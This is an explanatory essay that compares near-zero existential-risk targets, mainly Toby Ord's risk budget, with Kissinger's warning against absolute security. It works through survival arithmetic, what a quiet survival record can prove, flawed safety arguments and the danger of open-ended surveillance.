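# Do near-zero existential risk targets amount to a demand for absolute security?

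## What are absolute security and existential security?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Existential risk is the probability that one happens. Some philosophers who study the long-term future think humanity should bring this risk close to zero and keep it there for as long as humanity lasts. Any such goal is a near-zero target, and the condition it aims at is called existential security.

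Absolute security is an older idea, from the study of international relations. It means a condition in which no rival or danger could do any harm, and writers on foreign policy usually bring it up as a warning. The best-known version of that warning is in Henry Kissinger's *A World Restored* (1957), a history of the diplomacy that rebuilt Europe after Napoleon. Kissinger argued that if a state will accept nothing less than absolute security, it makes every other state insecure and no concession will satisfy it.

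Both ideas raise the question of control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, imagined a discovery that gives a great many individuals immense destructive power. If there is no defence against the technology and nobody can restrict access to it, civilization cannot last, because in a large enough population somebody will use it. In his later vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom adds that civilization might survive such a discovery only with far stronger policing and global governance. Whoever provided these would need power over everyone else. So a reader of Kissinger may well ask whether a near-zero target amounts to a demand for absolute security.

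### The power that nothing can reassure

Kissinger begins by distinguishing legitimate from revolutionary international orders. An order is legitimate, in his sense, when all the major powers accept its framework, meaning they roughly agree on which arrangements are workable and which aims and methods are permissible in foreign policy. Legitimacy requires less than justice. It does not prevent wars, but it limits them, because the states that fight are not trying to overthrow the order itself. An order becomes revolutionary when a power within it finds the framework itself oppressive. Kissinger's examples include Germany after the Treaty of Versailles.

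Kissinger thought a revolutionary power differs from other states in that "nothing can reassure it", not in being aggressive. Its motives may be defensive, and it may sincerely feel threatened, but all sovereign states feel threatened to some degree. A treaty or a buffer zone may calm an ordinary state with a grievance about a border, whereas a revolutionary power regards only the neutralization of its opponent as a sufficient guarantee. Kissinger concluded that one power's desire for absolute security "means absolute insecurity for all the others".

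The second half of the maxim follows easily from the first, because neutralizing an opponent means taking away its ability to do harm, and a state that can harm nobody usually cannot defend itself either. Its safety then depends on the goodwill of the power that disarmed it. Diplomacy cannot repair this, because diplomats have nothing to offer a government that treats every compromise as a tactical pause. Kissinger thought contented states were slow to see the problem because they tend to assume that the other side has a specific complaint and is overstating it to bargain, so they offer limited concessions to a power with unlimited objectives.

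Kissinger makes the same point in his chapter on the Congress of Vienna, the conference of 1814 and 1815 whose peace settlement lasted almost exactly a century. A power that could have all its wishes, he wrote, would want a world with no foreign danger, where every problem was as manageable as a domestic one. No other state would accept those terms, so the power could get such a world only by conquest. A settlement that states accept freely gives each of them relative security, and therefore relative insecurity, and leaves them all somewhat dissatisfied. Kissinger saw this widespread mild dissatisfaction as a condition of stability, since total satisfaction for one power would mean total dissatisfaction for the rest.

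He applied the warning not just to conquerors but also to victors who seek absolute security by making certain that a beaten enemy can never fight again. Their arguments may be perfectly reasonable, but the loser will not accept such a peace. The victors then have to maintain it by force, and the states with the most to gain from stability end up acting like revolutionaries. His example was Europe between the two world wars. This part of the argument matters most for near-zero targets, because their advocates are not would-be conquerors either and have good reasons for wanting safety.

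The pursuit of absolute security also tends to defeat itself. The political scientist Arnold Wolfers explained why in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952). Weapons for defence look much like weapons for attack, so other states arm in response and wipe out the gain. Wolfers called this the security dilemma, a term he took from the political scientist John Herz. Wolfers thought that only a country capable of world domination could even attempt absolute security, and that its fears would then turn inward and probably grow.

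Nuclear weapons made absolute security even harder to achieve. Kissinger, in *Central Issues of American Foreign Policy* (1968), observed that until the Second World War one could measure a state's strength by its ability to protect its population from attack. That measure no longer worked, because no foreseeable level of force, including missile defences, could keep the damage from a nuclear war below that of the two world wars.

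### Security as a matter of degree

Some people have denied that security comes in degrees. In *The concept of security* (1997), the political scientist David Baldwin cites the American general Jacob Devers, who held that a country is either secure or insecure: "If we are only half secure, we are not secure at all." Baldwin sided with Wolfers, who thought a nation can have more or less security, just as it can have more or less wealth or power. Each increment of security requires some sacrifice, and past a certain point it is no longer worth it.

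Baldwin himself defines security as "a low probability of damage to acquired values", where acquired values are whatever a person or country already has and wants to keep. On this definition, absolute security would be a zero probability of such damage, which Baldwin considers unattainable. He thinks hardly any objective can be completely attained, so anyone who wants security has to decide how much is enough.

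The definition also covers dangers that no enemy causes. A building code lowers the chance that an earthquake will destroy a town, without making earthquakes rarer or leaving the next town worse off. Baldwin therefore rejects the idea that more security for one party must always mean less for another, though it sometimes does, and the security dilemma is the standard case. Kissinger's maxim survives this objection because it concerns one power's demand for absolute security against its opponents. It does not imply that every gain in one party's safety reduces another's.

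### Existential catastrophe

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. The Alignment Forum's page *Existential risk* quotes his original definition, which covers any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, explains why extinction, the first half of that definition, has a category to itself. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the largest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. This is because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years, so the second war would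 prevent all the human history that could still follow.

The second half of the definition covers much more than extinction. Bostrom's 2013 paper sorts existential catastrophes into four classes, three of which leave survivors. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. One example Bostrom gives is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that achieves only a small part of the value it could have had and that nobody can feasibly correct. In subsequent ruination, things go well at first, but later developments permanently ruin them.

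The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, uses a simpler list of existential catastrophes: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia, which Ord describes as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Ord excludes disasters that humanity could eventually recover from, even new dark ages, terrible as they would be. A brutal world government would be an existential catastrophe if it could never fall. If it fell after two centuries, it would not be one, though it would still be one of the worst things ever to happen.

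So a near-zero target covers more than survival. A regime that protected humanity from extinction forever through a permanent tyranny would bring about one of the outcomes the target is supposed to exclude. It is less clear how reassuring this is, because people disagree about which futures are terrible, and Bostrom accepts that flawed realization and subsequent ruination are partly matters of value judgment. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves writes of existential catastrophe that it is "not completely clear what this notion amounts to". One open question in Greaves's survey is whether to define the catastrophe as a loss of potential or as a loss of expected value, meaning the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

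### Existential security

Existential security is Ord's term for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. To reach it, humanity has to deal with the largest risks of the coming decades and build lasting safeguards, in its institutions and habits, so that new dangers do not bring the risk back up. The safeguards have to last because a small risk repeated over enough centuries adds up to a large one, and the total risk over humanity's whole future has to be small.

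Ord describes this goal in two different ways. In one place he sums it up as making it "impossible to fail", a phrase that would have alarmed Kissinger. Elsewhere in the book he says that existential security does not require zero risk, that zero would be an impossible target, and that trying to reach it might well be counter-productive. Kissinger would have agreed with this second description.

Bostrom's position also has two sides. His "maxipok" rule tells people who want to benefit humanity as a whole to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Taken alone, this rule sets no level of safety that would be enough. But Bostrom presents maxipok as a rule of thumb, not a principle of absolute validity, because there are other moral ends. He also grants that nobody can eliminate existential risk completely. For example, a change in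 the physical state of empty space could have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach Earth at any moment.

The phrase "existential security" acquired a second meaning in the same year as Ord's book. Nathan Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, used it for a security policy framework centered on the survival of humanity in the face of human-made threats, ranging from the collapse of civilization to extinction. Rhys Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, continues this usage and presents the framework as an alternative to national security, while Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, criticize it. Near-zero targets concern Ord's meaning, the level of risk over time, but Sears's question of whose survival a security policy should serve will matter too.

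### Four ways for an aim to be absolute

Much of the difficulty in comparing Kissinger's idea with Ord's comes from the word "absolute", which can describe different parts of an aim. Baldwin argues that talk about security stays confused until the speaker specifies, among other things, how much security, at what cost, for whom and by what means. An extreme answer to each of these questions makes the aim absolute in a different way.

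- An aim is absolute in level if it allows no remaining risk, like that of a traveller who will board only a plane that cannot crash.
- An aim is absolute in priority if no cost is too high for it, like that of a town that goes on closing schools and clinics to add another inch to its flood wall.
- An aim is absolute in distribution if one party gets its safety at the expense of others, like that of a driver who keeps buying heavier cars, which protect the people inside and make a crash deadlier for everyone else.
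- An aim is absolute in means if it puts no limit on the control used, like that of parents who read all of a teenager's messages, follow the phone's location and would do anything else that might help.

A policy can be absolute in one of these senses and not the other. The campaign to eradicate smallpox was absolute in level, since it aimed at no cases anywhere, yet it made no country less safe. A secret police force might tolerate plenty of ordinary crime and still accept no limit on its methods. So defenders of a near-zero target cannot answer the whole charge by pointing out that they allow a small remaining risk, because that reply addresses only level, which is probably not what someone worried about surveillance was asking about.

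Kissinger's warning is mainly about how security is distributed, because one power becomes safe by making the others unsafe. The secondary problem is that such a power can never be reassured, and this depends on how much security it demands. If it accepts only the complete absence of danger, some danger always remains, and it always has a reason to demand more. It is therefore useful to ask anyone who seeks security what they would accept as enough, and whether they would really stop there.

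The maxim barely covers priority or means, beyond the remark that the way to absolute security is conquest. But an attempt to drive existential risk towards zero could go wrong on both priority and means without involving a rival state, for instance if a government watched all its citizens to stop the one who might build a weapon. The later sections therefore test near-zero targets against all four senses, beginning with level, where the claims are numerical and easiest to check.

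## How low would the risk have to go?

The best-known near-zero targets are stated in words rather than numbers, and the wording varies a lot, sometimes within one book. Ord's definition of existential security in *The Precipice* says that lasting safeguards should make it "almost impossible to fail", but the summary that would have alarmed Kissinger omits the "almost". Ord's wording is even looser in a 2021 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *How can we save the world*. He says that humanity has to keep bringing the risk "down and down and down", and that he wants it to be "just not really possible for groups to threaten the world".

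The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a level of risk that sounds lower. In *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he described a "long reflection", in which perhaps ten billion people would spend ten thousand years working out what is valuable before civilization commits itself to any particular future. He wanted this to happen once existential or extinction risks "have been reduced to basically zero". Later that year, in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he said the first stage was to bring extinction risks down "basically to zero", and called the result a kind of existential security. The later version mentions only extinction, so it would not cover the risk of a permanent tyranny.

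Taken literally, "basically zero" and "impossible to fail" would set the target at zero risk, or very close to it. But MacAskill was speaking off the cuff, and Ord was summarizing a chapter in a slogan. Ord's fuller account rejects zero as a target.

Ord proposes "a strict risk budget over our entire future", a limit on the total existential risk that humanity may accept, with a share for each century. He calls the budget a non-renewable resource because a century that uses up a large part of it leaves less for later ones.

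### A risk that stays the same

Suppose the risk is the same in every century, and call it r. Humanity then gets through one century with probability 1 − r, through two with probability (1 − r)², and through N centuries with probability (1 − r)^N. On average a catastrophe arrives after 1/r centuries. To see this, add up the chances of reaching the first century, the second, the third and so on:

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

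Ord estimates this century's existential risk at about 1 in 6. If it stayed at that level, he told Clearer Thinking, humanity would last six centuries on average. Halving the risk to 1 in 12 would add only six more, which he thinks does not fundamentally solve the problem. These averages somewhat overstate how long humanity would typically last, because a small chance of lasting much longer pulls them up. At 1 in 6 per century, humanity has about a 16 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries and under a 3 per cent chance of lasting twenty.

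A risk of 1 per cent per century would be a huge improvement, and Ord calls it an excellent start. But at that rate humanity would survive only 100 more centuries on average, which is 5 per cent of the time that *Homo sapiens* has already survived. Humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long, and its chance of survival would fall below half after 69 centuries.

Whether a 1 per cent risk counts as low depends on how far ahead one looks. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said that someone who puts today's risk at 1 per cent might think the present dangerous period could last a very long time. Ten thousand years is a very long time for a government, though it is short for a species.

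For humanity to have a chance P of lasting N centuries, a constant risk per century can be at most 1 − P^(1/N), which is very close to −ln(P)/N when the risk is small. The table gives this maximum for four horizons. The last three come from a 2020 podcast interview in which Ord said that a typical species lasts about a million years, that the Earth should stay habitable for 500 million to a billion years, and that some stars in the galaxy will still be burning in about 10 trillion years.

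| Years to survive | Centuries | Highest risk per century for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 145 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 9,950 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1 in 14,400 | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 995,000 |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 1 in 14.4 million | 1 in 95 million | 1 in 995 million |
| 10 trillion | 100 billion | 1 in 144 billion | 1 in 950 billion | 1 in 9.95 trillion |

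The permissible risk depends far more on the length of the future than on the degree of confidence required. Raising the required confidence from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the permissible risk about tenfold, while extending the future from ten thousand years to a billion cuts it 100,000-fold.

How low a risk MacAskill's phrase "basically zero" implies depends on the length of the long reflection, and he has given two different lengths. He spoke to Wiblin and Harris of ten thousand years, and to the Future of Life Institute of perhaps a million. For a 90 per cent chance of getting to the end of it, the risk per century could be at most 1 in 950 over ten thousand years, or 1 in 95,000 over a million. Neither limit is zero, and they differ by a factor of a hundred.

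A constant risk could also meet Ord's goal if it were low enough. Suppose the last stars die in a trillion years, and existential risk stays at 1 in 100 trillion per year until then. The total risk would be about 1 per cent, which is surely low enough for anyone. But that is 1 in a trillion per century, and it is hard to imagine what keeping risk at that level would involve.

### A risk that keeps falling

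Ord's own route is to let the risk fall over time, so that the early centuries, which will find it hardest to be very safe, get the largest shares of the budget. In his worked example the risk is 1 per cent in the first century and then falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9 per cent, 0.81 per cent and so on. The chance of surviving all of them is

0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × … ≈ 0.9046

So humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, no matter how many centuries went by.

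The chance of avoiding catastrophe is close to 90 per cent because the risks add up to 10 per cent. The first is 0.01 and each is 0.9 times the one before, so their sum is 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. If the risks of all the centuries add up to S, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is at least 1 − S and at most e^(−S). For a 90 per cent chance, a total of 10 per cent is therefore always low enough and a total above about 10.5 per cent is always too high, however humanity divides it up. The risk may rise for a while, for instance when somebody invents a dangerous new technology, as long as the total stays within this budget.

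*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks 2008), a paper on what it takes for anything from a computer file to a civilization to last for ever, offers a way to measure such schedules. The measure is the number of periods at the starting level of risk that would be as dangerous as the whole infinite future. For Ord's example, it is ten centuries. Following Ord's schedule for ever would give humanity about the same chance of survival as running a 1 per cent risk per century for a thousand years and then becoming perfectly safe.

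The first ten centuries use up about 65 per cent of the risk budget and the first 22 use up about 90 per cent, so little remains for the rest. By the 45th century the risk has to be below 1 in 10,000, and by the 101st it has to be about 1 in 3.8 million. Ord thinks this may be easier than it sounds, partly because some safeguards protect many centuries at once. Still, the next few generations face much milder demands than their remote descendants.

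Kissinger would probably have asked at what level of risk people could stop trying to do better. With a flat target of, say, 1 in 95 million per century, they could stop once they reached it and just maintain what they have. Ord's schedule has no such level, because each century has to achieve a lower risk than the last. This makes it uncomfortably similar to the demands of a power that nothing can reassure. But the schedule fixes in advance how much risk each century may run, so a century that keeps to its share has done enough. It can also know that it has, if it can measure the risk, which is far from certain.

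The current level of risk is a bigger problem for the schedule than the long run. If this century's risk is 1 in 6, it alone exceeds a total budget of 10 per cent, and later generations cannot raise the overall chance of survival above 5 in 6. If the risk then dropped to 1 per cent next century and followed Ord's schedule from there, the overall chance would be about 75 per cent. If it instead fell from 1 in 6 by only a tenth per century, the chance would be about 17 per cent. This is why Ord wants a steep drop in this century's risk first, followed by gradual reductions.

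### Survival for ever

In Ord's example, humanity has a good chance of surviving for ever, but not every falling risk allows this. A constant yearly risk r, however small, makes catastrophe certain in the end, because the chance of surviving N years, (1 − r)^N, shrinks towards zero as N grows. Eubanks points out that humanity therefore has no hope of lasting for ever unless the yearly risk keeps falling towards zero.

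The risk per century must fall towards zero for humanity to have any chance of surviving for ever, but that is not sufficient, because the risks must also have a finite sum. If r is the risk in a given century, 1 − r is never greater than e^(−r), so the chance of surviving every century is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of survival goes to zero. If the sum is finite, then after some point the remaining risks add up to less than a half, and from then on humanity has a better than even chance of surviving for ever. Only finitely many centuries come before that point, and humanity has some chance of getting through each of them, so its overall chance of surviving for ever is above zero.

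Suppose, for example, that the risk in century k is 1 per cent divided by k, so it is 1 per cent in the first century, 0.5 per cent in the second, 0.33 per cent in the third and so on. The risk falls towards zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so an existential catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. But it could take a very long time. Over the first 10 million centuries, or a billion years, the risks add up to only about 17 per cent, and the chance of survival is still about 85 per cent. That chance would not fall to 50 per cent for roughly 7 × 10^29 centuries, long after the last stars had died.

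So a policy can fail completely if the goal is to survive forever but do very well if the goal is to survive a billion years. I think it is fair to read Ord as having the second goal, since he writes of surviving until "some external insurmountable limit", such as the death of the last stars.

 Either way, his wording does not depend on an infinite future.

The difference matters most for dangers that nobody can remove. Eubanks gives the example of data stored on hard drives that each have a 50 per cent chance of failing in any year. The owner replaces any copy that fails and adds one more copy every year. If the drives fail independently, the data have about a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever. But if there is any constant chance that all the drives fail at once, for instance because a giant comet hits the planet, the chance of the data lasting for ever is zero. Eubanks concludes that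 a programme of this kind has to eliminate "all constant probabilities of universal destruction".

Bostrom's example of a change in the state of empty space may well be a danger of this sort. Anyone who insisted on literally surviving forever would have to eliminate every such danger or keep reducing it without end, and that aim would in effect be absolute in level. Someone content with a billion years can accept a constant risk that is small enough to fit in the budget.

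The arithmetic so far treats the risk as known, but doubt about the risk can greatly change the chance of long-run survival. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that humanity is practically out of danger, and otherwise thinks it faces a constant risk of 1 per cent per century. That person should put this century's risk at 0.1 per cent, or 1 in 1,000. A constant risk of 1 in 1,000 per century would leave humanity about 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting a million years. But this person should put the chance at about 90 per cent, because most of the estimated risk comes from doubt about whether the danger exists, not from a danger sure to recur. So an estimate for a single century is weak evidence on its own about whether the long-run target is within reach, and whether anyone could tell the two situations apart is a further question.

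### Safer than nature

Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers are a useful benchmark, because humanity has always lived with them. Ord puts the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, though he stresses that this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. His main evidence is that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk had been 1 per cent per century, our chance of surviving that long would have been about 1 in 500 million. At 1 in 10,000 per century, it would have been about 82 per cent.

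We cannot tell from the track record whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or lower still, and Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it supports a figure below about 1 in 2,000. A typical species lasts about 10,000 centuries, which suggests a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. The argument also assumes that the risk has not been growing, so it does not show that the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered pandemics is low.

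Even a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century leaves humanity only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years ((1 − 1/10,000)^10,000), and practically no chance of surviving a billion. If humanity removed every danger of its own making but left natural risk at this level, it would use up a 10 per cent risk budget in about 100,000 years, half as long as the species has already existed.

So over long horizons a near-zero target requires much more than a return to the safety of the past. A constant risk that gives a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years is about ten times lower than Ord's estimate of natural risk, and for a billion years it is almost 10,000 times lower. At that level even very remote dangers matter. Ord told Clearer Thinking that the chance of a supernova close enough to cause trouble in the next century is something like 1 in 50 million. If every such supernova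 led to an existential catastrophe, this risk alone would be nearly twice the total risk allowed by the billion-year target. Ord estimates a much lower chance, 1 in a billion, that an exploding star wipes out humanity.

Astronomers have already reduced the estimated risk from one natural danger to roughly this level, at least for now. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once every 100 million years, which is a 1 in a million chance per century. Astronomers have scanned about 99 per cent of the sky and found no such asteroid on course to hit the Earth, so Ord puts the chance for the next century at about 1 in 150 million. This estimate covers only one danger over one century.

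Engineering targets are usually far less strict than these figures. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on space habitats, uses a 99 per cent chance of getting through a century without a catastrophic event as a design example, with the caveat that this is not a risk standard for society. That target requires a hazard of no more than about 1 in 10,000 per year. This equals the 1 per cent per century that Ord calls an excellent start, and is almost a million times the constant annual risk that would give humanity a 90 per cent chance of lasting a billion years.

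A near-zero target covers the sum of all existential dangers, including those that nobody has invented yet. Governments have sometimes aimed at zero for a single danger, such as smallpox, which was one virus that vaccinators could trace to its last case. On Ord's schedule, the next century could still carry a risk of 1 per cent. Since some risk always remains, the target is not absolute in level. But for anyone who wants humanity to last a million years or more, the risk would eventually have to fall far below any that a state has ever tried to guarantee.

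## Could anyone know that the target had been met?

A flat target seems to pass Kissinger's test. People who want existential risk below 1 in 95 million per century, which would give humanity a 90 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, can say exactly what would satisfy them, unlike a power that nothing can reassure. But the target is of little use unless somebody can tell when it has been met. The evidence would have to be either a long record without catastrophes or a convincing argument that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

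### What a quiet record can prove

Suppose a certain kind of disaster has not happened in n centuries. If the risk were p per century, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that excludes every risk above roughly 3/n. Drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If 3,000 patients took a drug and none had a stroke, the risk of a stroke is probably below 1 in 1,000.

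*Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries, which lets us bound the natural risk only at about 1 in 670 per century. Ord's figure of 1 in 2,000 is less cautious, because our species would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving this long at that level of risk, so we cannot rule out a somewhat higher risk from this record.

To confirm a risk of 1 in 95 million in the same way, humanity would need about 285 million centuries without an existential catastrophe. That is 28.5 billion years, about twice the present age of the universe. The same problem arises for shorter horizons. If a constant risk gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of reaching any chosen horizon, confirming that risk takes about 28 times as long as the horizon.

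Surviving one century is very little evidence that the risk was low. Suppose someone thinks Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk this century and an estimate of 1 per cent are equally likely to be correct. If the century passes without a catastrophe, that person should be only 54 per cent confident in the lower figure.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. Treating 1 in 670 as the actual natural risk would give a figure about fifteen times Ord's estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such upper bounds in later decisions to be conservative may backfire. They think it is better to be candid and use all available information. For existential risk, that means looking beyond humanity's own record.

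### Only survivors can look back

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) made the most careful attempt to bound the natural risk, in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assumed a constant yearly rate of extinction and calculated how probable 200,000 years of survival would be at different rates. At any rate above 1 in 14,000 per year, survival would be at least a million times less probable than at a very low rate, so they consider such rates all but impossible. At 1 in 87,000 it would be ten times less probable, and they think the true rate is probably lower. These bounds are about 1 in 140 and 1 in 870 per century. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, some 2 million years ago, lowers the second bound to about 1 in 8,700 per century.

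Humanity's long survival may be weak evidence that the risk of extinction is low, because only survivors can look back on their past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection by adding a step that humans had to take before they could study their own history, such as acquiring language or science. In their simplest model, the step happens by chance at a constant rate. Even if it normally takes vastly longer than 200,000 years, the corrected bounds on the extinction rate stay within a factor of two of the originals. This is because, if extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few populations that developed science would have done so very quickly, and they would look back on about 1,000 years of history, not 200,000.

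Humanity's survival record is weak evidence only if observers like us take an almost fixed time to emerge, close to 200,000 years, which would make earlier observers practically impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, because some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while the same change reached Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Their bounds on the extinction rate also fit evidence that survivorship bias can hardly distort, such as the extinction rates of other mammals.

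Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the bounds need no correction. A Martian who had watched the Earth all along, and who would have been around to see humanity die out, would conclude from humanity's survival that the risk is probably low. A human who knows the same history should conclude the same thing, even though no human could have observed an extinction. In Thomas's view, the correction wrongly takes for granted that humans lasted long enough to study their past, when this is itself evidence that the risk was low.

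So the objection does little to weaken the bounds on either analysis. But the bounds are much too loose for a near-zero target. Even 1 in 8,700 per century is about 11,000 times what the billion-year target allows. The bounds also cover only extinction, and only dangers that have not grown since prehistory. For a new danger, the record is far too short. For example, eight decades without a nuclear war bound its risk at only about 1 in 27 per year.

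### Safety arguments can be wrong

People often know very small probabilities without waiting for a long record. The odds of winning a lottery are an example, since anyone can work them out from the rules. So perhaps scientists could show by argument that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this is harder than it looks. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake. The actual risk is therefore

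(risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in 100 million, roughly what the billion-year target requires, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes about 1 in 100 million to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 1 in a million. The total is about 1 in a million, a hundred times the reported figure. Making the argument more precise would barely help, because nearly all the risk comes from the chance that it is wrong.

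Doubt about a risk estimate that is already close to zero nearly always raises it, because there is almost no room for the truth to be lower. By contrast, Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities, a mistake could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than reported.

The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Serious mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. They had assumed that only one of the two main lithium isotopes in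 the bomb would contribute to the reaction, but the other contributed too. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Bostrom thinks we may count ourselves lucky that this was the calculation that went wrong. A decade earlier, scientists on the American atomic bomb project had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If they had been wrong, life on Earth would have ended in 1945.

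Particle colliders provide the best-documented cases. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up in the United States, physicists put the risk that it would produce a kind of matter that could consume the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues point out that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety case, which relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies. It ignored the fact that people could only be looking back from a planet that had survived. Their corrected bound was less than 1 in a trillion per year.

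Ord and colleagues treat this as a proven flaw, but if Thomas is right, the argument from the Earth's survival needed no correction. Experts therefore disagree even about whether one of the most closely studied safety arguments was flawed.

Several independent arguments that a risk is tiny can help a lot. For CERN's Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any tiny black holes it produced would evaporate, that any which did not evaporate would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if black holes could persist and shed their charge, white dwarfs and neutron stars would not last as long as astronomers observe. If each argument independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But they are not fully independent, since the same physicists made all of them using much of the same physics.

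*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10^-40, and objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far larger than the estimate. Ord and colleagues also found the safety report on CERN's collider insufficient on its own. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of destroying the Earth could be no more than about 1 in 6.5 million, and they found no plausible numbers that met even this limit without substantial further argument. They asked for more analysis, and CERN switched the collider on.

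A near-zero target is much harder to verify than the safety of one machine, because it covers every existential danger, including those nobody has thought of. Physicists cannot calculate the risk from an unknown technology. Ord puts the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers this century at 1 in 30. When Wiblin and colleagues asked him about that number, he said he found it harder to explain why it was not higher than why it was not lower. That guess alone is more than three times the total risk that Ord's example schedule allows for its first century.

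### A target that never lets anyone stop

If a group of powerful governments used the billion-year target as a stopping rule, they would keep adding precautions until somebody showed that existential risk was below 1 in 95 million per century. Nobody would ever be able to show this, so however many laboratories the governments closed, they could truthfully say that the proof was still missing. People who objected would be in much the same position as the diplomats who had to deal with Kissinger's revolutionary power, since nothing they could offer would be enough.

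A long period without attacks would not show that the target had been met either. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis calls for policing that can stop any individual or small group "with extremely high reliability". If a worldwide system of this kind ran for fifty years without an attack, its supporters could say that it had deterred attackers, and its critics could say that there had never been any. Both groups would have expected no attacks. If the police foiled an attack, that would be a reason to expand the system.

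Ord and colleagues reply to the related complaint that their reasoning would prohibit everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out a disaster. They say there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works for pencils but not for a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses, because the danger from the laboratory has a plausible mechanism.

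But the reply does put some limit on precautions. A police force that can watch everyone could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe itself by making a tyranny permanent, and the argument that it would never do so may also be flawed. Governments that apply the same doubt to their precautions as to other risks cannot keep adding precautions of this kind indefinitely.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar worry, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities matter, a big enough imagined disaster could justify banning almost anything. It replies that this worry doesn't currently apply to artificial intelligence, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. This is a good answer while the risk is high, but it gets weaker as humanity approaches the target, because doubt about the estimates would make up more and more of the remaining risk.

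A better answer from defenders of near-zero targets is that most uses of a target do not require proof that anyone has met it. A risk budget can help people choose between two policies if they can tell which one leaves less risk. Searching the sky for large asteroids was worthwhile whatever the total level of existential risk. Engineers and doctors also have to act on rough estimates, since doing nothing is a choice too.

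Ord does not ask for proof either. In a passage that *what is existential security* quotes, he writes that humanity does not need to foresee all future risks now. It is enough to be on a course where people take new risks seriously and manage them "successfully right from their onset", or avoid them altogether. Outsiders can check much of this, such as whether laboratories report their accidents and whether anyone assesses a new technology before it spreads. Where a risk estimate also predicts smaller and more common disasters, Ord and colleagues suggest comparing those predictions with what happens. None of this would prove that the risk is 1 in 95 million, but it could show whether things are getting better or worse.

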